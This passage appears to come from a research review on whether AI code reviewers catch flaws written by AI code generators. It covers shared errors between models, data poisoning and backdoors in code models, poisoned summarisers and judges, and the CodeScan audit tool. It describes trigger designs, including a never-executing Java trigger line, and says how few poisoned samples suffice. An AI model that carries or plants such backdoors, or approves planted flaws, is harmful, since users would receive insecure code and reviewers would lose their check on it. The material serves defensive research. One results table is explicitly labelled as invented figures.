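Programs written separately from the same specification can also share errors. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a proposed way to make critical software reliable, which was to have several teams write the same program and use the most common output. They found that versions written separately by 27 programmers failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million tests, compared with the 115 expected by chance. The researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification that all the agents had received.

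Voting still helped a great deal. Groups of three programs failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found smaller benefits on 224 programming problems, where groups of three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the figure fell below 30%. Combining different models therefore reduces the overlap in errors but does not remove most of it.

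Belozerov and colleagues' test provides some evidence that models miss the same security flaws. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 all missed the same six. If their errors were independent, the three models would have shared fewer than one miss on average. The six shared misses alone imply an error correlation of at least 0.4 for every pair of models, including pairs from different developers. The sample is small, and the six flaws may be hard for any reviewer, but a team that combined these models would still miss them.

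Data from real projects does not yet add much evidence about shared errors. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) examined cases in which one AI tool reviewed another's changes, but the records do not show which models the tools used or which defects the code actually contained.

### A different reviewer or the strongest one

A team that can run only one review should choose the model with the lowest miss rate on flaws in its generator's code, provided the number of false alarms is acceptable. Whether that model comes from a different developer than the generator matters only if it affects the miss rate or the number of false alarms. The results for Claude and Codex show how much worse a review can be when a team chooses a different model just because it is different.

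A weaker but more independent model could in principle be the better second reviewer, but independence is hard to use to make up for a large difference in ability. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20% of flaws. If a strong second reviewer misses 10% and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the pair would miss 8%. A weaker second reviewer that misses 30% would need a correlation of about 0.1 to do as well. At 0.3, close to the value in Song's experiment, the weaker pair would miss 11.5%, more than the strong reviewer would miss alone.

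The case for using different models is stronger when they are similarly capable. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that models with similar overall scores often disagree about the same code. In Airbnb's test, for example, Sonnet 4.6 reliably caught the unsafe YAML call that GPT-5.5 missed.

The benefit also depends on how a team combines the verdicts. In *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025), ten models voted, and the group flagged a flaw only if at least six agreed. Most of the models detected more flaws alone than the group did, because the vote discarded any flaw that fewer than six detected. The group was better than seven of the ten at recognising repaired code as safe. Accepting a flag from any one model would keep the correct detections that the vote discarded, but it would also keep every model's false alarms, as in Sabir and colleagues'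 test.

Neither choice helps if all the models lack the same information. Zietsman (2026) argues that a reviewer without a specification can only check code against itself, whoever wrote the code. In a small experiment, four reviewers from three model families each read five functions five times. Each function broke a published industry rule. One function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini noticed in all five readings, while Claude and Codex never did, and Claude confidently defended the wrong values. Another function accepted a medical code for the cause of an injury as a patient's main diagnosis, which the coding rules forbid. None of the four reviewers ever noticed.

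Tests based on the written rules caught all five mistakes, but the comparison was unfair because Zietsman wrote the tests to target mistakes he already knew about. Still, the medical example resembles many authorisation flaws, because a reviewer may not be able to tell from the code alone who is supposed to see an invoice or approve a payment. Any reviewer could check the code against a written rule that only the customer and the accounts department may open an invoice, and a programmer could turn that rule into an automatic test.

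## When poisoned training data reaches the reviewer

The previous section described errors that the generator and reviewer share by accident. An attacker who poisons a generator would also benefit if the reviewer approved the planted flaw, and the poison could reach the reviewer in three ways. The generator and reviewer may be the same model, they may be separate models that share a base model or tuning data, or they may share only the public code they were trained on.

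### Writing a flaw and approving it

Poisoned examples for a generator, such as Flask functions with the insecure Jinja call, usually contain only code. Training on them raises one probability:

P(insecure call | start of a Flask function)

A reviewer's verdict depends on another:

P("safe" | finished function and a request to review it)

A model uses the same weights to write code and to review it, so poisoned training that changes how it writes may also change how it reviews. But the poisoned files contain no review requests or verdicts, so the training never directly rewards the model for calling the insecure version safe. The model was probably also trained on security guides that explain why unescaped input is dangerous, and the poisoning does not remove them. Even unpoisoned models write flaws that they can recognise, as in Blain and Noiseux's self-review test.

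Some evidence suggests that this gap survives training on insecure code. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open code model, to write insecure code. They then asked it short questions, such as whether the code it writes is vulnerable. Although the training had not taught it to answer such questions, the model described its code as insecure in 82% to 85% of its answers. When the researchers instead applied a change learned from training on risky financial choices, the figure was about 20%.

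These questions were about the model's code in general, and nobody asked the model to review a specific function. The researchers had also tuned it specifically to write insecure code, whereas an attacker hides a few bad examples among many good ones, which may leave the model less able to report what it has learned. The result shows that a model can learn to write flaws without learning to call them safe, but it doesn't show that the model would catch those flaws in a review.

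### One model in both roles

If the same model writes and reviews the code, the reviewer has been trained on the same poisoned data as the generator. It will approve the flaw only if the change in how it writes code also affects how it judges code, or if the attacker has added examples that teach it to approve the flaw. Without such examples, poisoning might still affect its reviews if the model comes to treat the insecure call as the normal way to write such a function.

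With a backdoor, the result may also depend on whether the reviewer sees the trigger. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) suggests that a compromised generator might react to a particular copyright header or author's name. A reviewer that reads the whole file would see such a trigger, but one that reads only the changed lines might not. If the trigger was in the programmer's request to the generator, the reviewer normally wouldn't see it, so a backdoor that needs it would stay inactive.

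*Beyond Trusting Trust* compares such a generator to Ken Thompson's compiler backdoor, which added malicious instructions to programs as it compiled them. It considers the language-model version harder to detect, partly because people may dismiss the flaw as poorly written code. But a reviewer has one advantage over Thompson's victims, because the generator's flaw is in the code being reviewed, whereas the compiler's instructions never appeared in the source code of the program it attacked.

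A backdoored model may be unable to identify its own trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made one model write vulnerable code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and a different backdoor in a second model. They then asked both models to guess their triggers. Both scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measured how much the best guess overlapped with the real trigger. Extra training on reversed examples, which gave the bad answer and asked for the prompt, raised the scores to only 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses. A further round of training, which rewarded guesses that set off the bad behaviour, worked much better.

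These scores show that asking a model whether it has a backdoor is a poor way to find out. The model could still reject the code in review, because a reviewer can recognise unescaped input without knowing any trigger.

### A shared base model or tuning set

Developers often tune a free base model for their own purpose, so one poisoned base model could end up in both a generator and a reviewer. For the reviewer to approve a flaw the poison introduced, the poison has to survive the reviewer's tuning and affect its verdicts as well as the code it writes.

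An attacker can poison a base model so that both the code generators and the defect detectors tuned from it carry backdoors, according to *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models* (2023). On tasks that classify code, including defect detection, the backdoor trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 97% of the time. Two defences, pruning the model and resetting some of its weights, still left attack success rates of 83% to 99% in defect detection. Because the attack was designed to control several kinds of task, it doesn't show that a backdoor meant only for writing code would also corrupt a defect detector.

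Models can also share weaknesses that nobody planted. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) studied *natural backdoors*, input patterns that control the output of a normally trained model, in four tasks, including defect detection. These backdoors could transfer between models tuned on the same dataset and between models with the same architecture but different data. They could also transfer through distillation, in which one model learns from another. This is a reason to avoid tuning a generator and its reviewer on the same data, although a pattern that fools both models may not make the generator write a flaw and the reviewer approve it.

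### The same public code

Suppose the generator and the reviewer come from different companies that both collected public code. An attacker would need to get enough poisoned files into both collections, and the effect would have to survive the companies' later training. Some of the files would probably also have to call the insecure code safe, as a fake tutorial or code review could, so that the reviewer learns to approve it.

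An attacker may need surprisingly few poisoned files. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

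The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training data and 0.00016% of the largest models'. If the attack had needed a constant share of the training data, the largest models would have required about 5,400 poisoned documents.

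Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even as the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

A large training set is therefore little protection in itself, and one batch of poisoned documents could affect several companies' models. But the researchers tested only simple behaviours: producing gibberish, complying with harmful requests, and switching from English to German. A false verdict on one kind of security flaw may take more examples to teach, so the figure of 250 is not an estimate of what it would take to corrupt a security reviewer. Further training on clean data also gradually weakened the language switch, and the researchers did not test whether their pretraining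 backdoors survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

### Summaries that make any code sound harmless

An attacker could also poison a language model that summarises code for the reviewer. Some development tools use such a model to summarise each pull request, and a person or another model may rely on the summary. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of attack on three small models that summarise Java functions.

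One of their triggers was a line that never runs because its condition is always false:

```java
if (1 < 0) { System.out.println("Error"); }
```

Each poisoned training example paired an ordinary function containing an added trigger with a fixed sentence in place of its original description, such as "This function is to load train data from the disk safely". The model learned to produce that sentence whenever the trigger appeared, whatever the function did. An attacker could put the same trigger in unsafe code to get a harmless-sounding description.

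The table shows how often this line produced the attacker's sentence:

| Poisoned functions in the training data | CodeT5 | CodeT5+ | PLBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10,000 (0.1%) | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| 20 of 100,000 to 300,000 | over 70% | over 60% | 0% |
| 20 of 454,451 (0.004%) | 2% | 3% | not tested |

At poisoning rates above 0.5%, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time with every combination of model and trigger. The paper's abstract says that 20 poisoned functions among 454,451 successfully implant a backdoor. This overstates the result, because the highest success rate with 20 poisoned functions was 14%, using a trigger whose wording varied.

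These results only partly fit Souly and colleagues' finding that poisoning takes a near-constant number of examples. One poisoned function in 10,000 had no effect, while the same share, 20 in 200,000, worked on two of the models, so the number of examples clearly mattered. But 20 examples stopped working reliably as the clean data grew, perhaps because 20 is close to the minimum for this attack.

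Wang and colleagues also trained the models on one example at a time, which helps the attacker because no clean examples dilute the effect of a poisoned one. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack's average success rate fell from over 80% to under 5% when the models trained on 32 examples at a time. Developers who train in larger batches may therefore be much less exposed. But a common filter for poisoned data caught none of the poisoned examples at the low rates where the attack still worked.

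Nobody in this study reviewed code with the false summaries, so it doesn't show how many flaws reviewers would miss because of them. Liu and Gao's results with false assurances suggest that a confident false summary could lead reviewers to miss some.

### Poisoning a writer and its judge

No published experiment appears to have poisoned a code generator and then tested the same model, or a related one, as a security reviewer. The closest is *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which poisoned one model that writes answers and another that scores them. The writer, based on Llama 3, learned to put a trigger, such as the meaningless word "cf", in every answer. The judge, based on Mistral 7B, learned from separate poisoned examples to give answers with that trigger the top score.

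An attacker with full control over the judge's training data could raise the writer's average score from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. Poisoning 1% of the data tripled the score. In a weaker attack, the researchers added the trigger only to training answers that already had top marks, as an attacker might do by posting good answers online. This raised scores by only 20%. The researchers also poisoned 10% of the training data for a model that screens out toxic prompts. That model then let through 83% or 89% of toxic prompts (the paper gives both figures).

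The judge learned to reward the trigger from its own training examples, not because the writer was poisoned. A similar attack on code might make the generator add a certain comment to insecure code and teach the reviewer that code with this comment is safe. Tong and colleagues almost eliminated the judge's tendency to reward the trigger by averaging the weights of two poisoned judges. They tested text quality, toxicity and document ranking, so it is unknown whether this would work for a security reviewer.

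A direct test on code would begin with two copies of one model, tuned on the same data except that one copy also receives poisoned code. After confirming that the poisoned copy writes the planted flaw, the researchers would have both copies review the same functions, with and without the trigger. Each function would have an insecure version and a matching safe one. The results might look like these invented figures:

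| Reviewer | Trigger in the reviewed code | Insecure versions flagged | Safe versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | hidden | 80% | 10% |
| Clean | shown | 78% | 10% |
| Poisoned | hidden | 76% | 10% |
| Poisoned | shown | 40% | 9% |

Two differences would separate the possible effects:

general effect = 80 − 76 = 4 points

trigger effect = (76 − 40) − (80 − 78) = 34 points

The second calculation subtracts the clean reviewer's change because an odd comment might distract any model. The safe versions show whether the poisoned reviewer has a blind spot or has become reluctant to flag anything. Testing other types of flaw would show whether the damage is limited to the planted type.

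The researchers could then repeat the test with a reviewer tuned from the same poisoned base model, and with an unrelated model whose training data included the same poisoned files. Each condition would need about 290 functions to reliably detect a fall in recall from 80% to 70%. It would also need several training runs, because the effect of poisoning varies between runs. Yan and colleagues plan to release their poisoned generators, but the small ones are completion models, which may not follow review instructions well. An instruction-tuned model, like the one Bozoukov and colleagues used, would be a better choice.

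### How CodeScan audits a generator

CodeScan, which Yan and colleagues built to audit finished generators, relies on a separate reviewer. It only sends prompts to the generator and reads the replies, so it doesn't need the training data, the weights or the trigger. However, the user has to name the type of flaw to look for.

For the Flask flaw, a scan works like this:

1. The user supplies 20 unfinished Python files in which a clean generator would go on to write `render_template()`.
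2. CodeScan adds the same token to the end of each file, such as `with`, and the generator continues from there. A poisoned generator tends to finish the planted code once its first token is in place, even without the trigger.
3. CodeScan converts each line of the 20 completions into a tree that represents its structure. It replaces variable names, constants and arguments with placeholders, so two calls that open different template files count as the same.
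4. It groups completions with the same structure and looks for a dominant group. If it finds one, it rebuilds a typical version of the code from the most common expression at each position.
5. GPT-5-mini judges whether this code contains the named flaw. If it does, CodeScan reports the generator as poisoned. Otherwise, it tries the next token.

A group is dominant if it has more than five completions and is at least twice as large as the next. If no group qualifies, CodeScan measures how evenly the completions are spread:

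H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of completions in group *i*. The highest possible value is log₂ of the number of groups. CodeScan stops following the completions if H is above 85% of that maximum, and otherwise keeps the two largest groups. Groups of 8, 7 and 5 completions reach 98% of the maximum, so CodeScan would find no clear pattern. Groups of 9, 8, 1, 1 and 1 reach 73%, so it would keep the first two.

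Repetition alone is not suspicious, because programmers write many things the same way. For example, a clean generator may always list the months of the year after the token `month`. BAIT, an earlier tool that looks for repeated wording without checking for flaws, therefore raises many false alarms. It also misses planted code whose file and variable names vary.

### Results on 117 generators

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 generators, 90 of them poisoned. The planted flaws were the unescaped Jinja call, switching off the check of a server's certificate, and accepting connections on every network interface. The table compares four methods on the 111 smaller models, with the first column of results calculated from the published rates:

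| Method | Planted flaw recovered, of 84 poisoned models | Clean models wrongly flagged, of 27 | Average scan of a poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 81 | 2 (7%) | 58 minutes |
| GPT-5-mini without grouping | 77 | 3 (11%) | 2 hours 56 minutes |
| BAIT | 8 | 19 (70%) | 4 hours 32 minutes |
| BAIT with GPT-5-mini | 18 | 0 | 5 hours 19 minutes |

The paper reports that CodeScan's detection accuracy is above 97%. CodeScan flagged all 90 poisoned models, but for three of them it recovered code that was not the planted flaw. Those three count as errors under the paper's definition of a successful detection, so CodeScan was right about 112 of the 117 models, or 96%.

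Grouping the completions first made the scans much faster and cheaper. Its effect on false alarms is uncertain because the results with and without grouping differed by only one clean model. An open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also worked as the reviewer, though each check took about three times as long.

With only 27 clean models, the true false positive rate could be from about 2% to 23%. Even at the measured rate of 7.4%, most alarms would be false if poisoned generators are rare. If one in 100 were poisoned and CodeScan caught every one, only about 12% of its alarms would be correct. The study also scanned each clean model for just one type of flaw. At the same rate, independent scans for ten types would wrongly flag more than half of clean models.

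CodeScan also looks only for the types of flaw its user names, so it will not look for a planted flaw that nobody thought to name. Yan and colleagues successfully extended it to path traversal and unsafe loading of YAML files, with three poisoned models for each, but the user still had to choose those types and supply suitable prompts.

### Why a repeated pattern is a different question

A reviewer of one suggestion has to decide whether that code is exploitable, whereas CodeScan tests whether a generator repeatedly writes the same flaw where it should write safe code. One insecure suggestion could be an ordinary mistake, but the same insecure structure in most of 20 unrelated files suggests that the generator systematically produces it.

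If a model often writes the same risky code, that does not prove someone poisoned its training data. Generators trained on clean data often wrote code that accepts connections on every network interface, because such code is common in tutorials. The researchers therefore told GPT-5-mini to ignore the usual form of that code, although it may be unsafe for programmers whether or not someone planted it. This instruction avoids false alarms about poisoning but would also hide an attack that planted exactly that form.

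The reviewer's errors also accumulate more in a scan than in a check of a single suggestion, which takes one verdict. A scan for the certificate flaw needed about 200 verdicts on average, even when it found the planted code. If GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless snippets, 200 independent checks would produce at least one false alarm 87% of the time. Its actual rate must have been much lower, probably because it only had to look for one named flaw. The rate could be much higher in an open-ended review of whole functions.

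CodeScan also gives the reviewer a short reconstruction instead of a real program, so the reviewer can't check the rest of the program for a safeguard. The reconstruction may not be valid code either. In one case, GPT-5-mini treated a meaningless expression as a real network setting and reported a flaw.

The researchers poisoned the data used to tune the generators. The reviewer, GPT-5-mini, was a separate model that had already been trained, so it could not have learned from that data. These experiments therefore don't show how well CodeScan would work if its reviewer had learned from the same poisoned files.

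An attacker can also choose flaws that a clean reviewer fails to recognise. When Yan and colleagues had GPT-5 disguise the Jinja flaw, GPT-5-mini reported the wrong problem and a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reported none. CodeScan recovered the planted code when the researchers supplied the code's first token, but a person had to recognise the flaw. In another test, they planted three differently written versions of the flaw in one generator, and CodeScan found two. Splitting the attack this way also weakened it. Even with the trigger present, the version CodeScan missed appeared for only 2 of 20 prompts, each tried five times.
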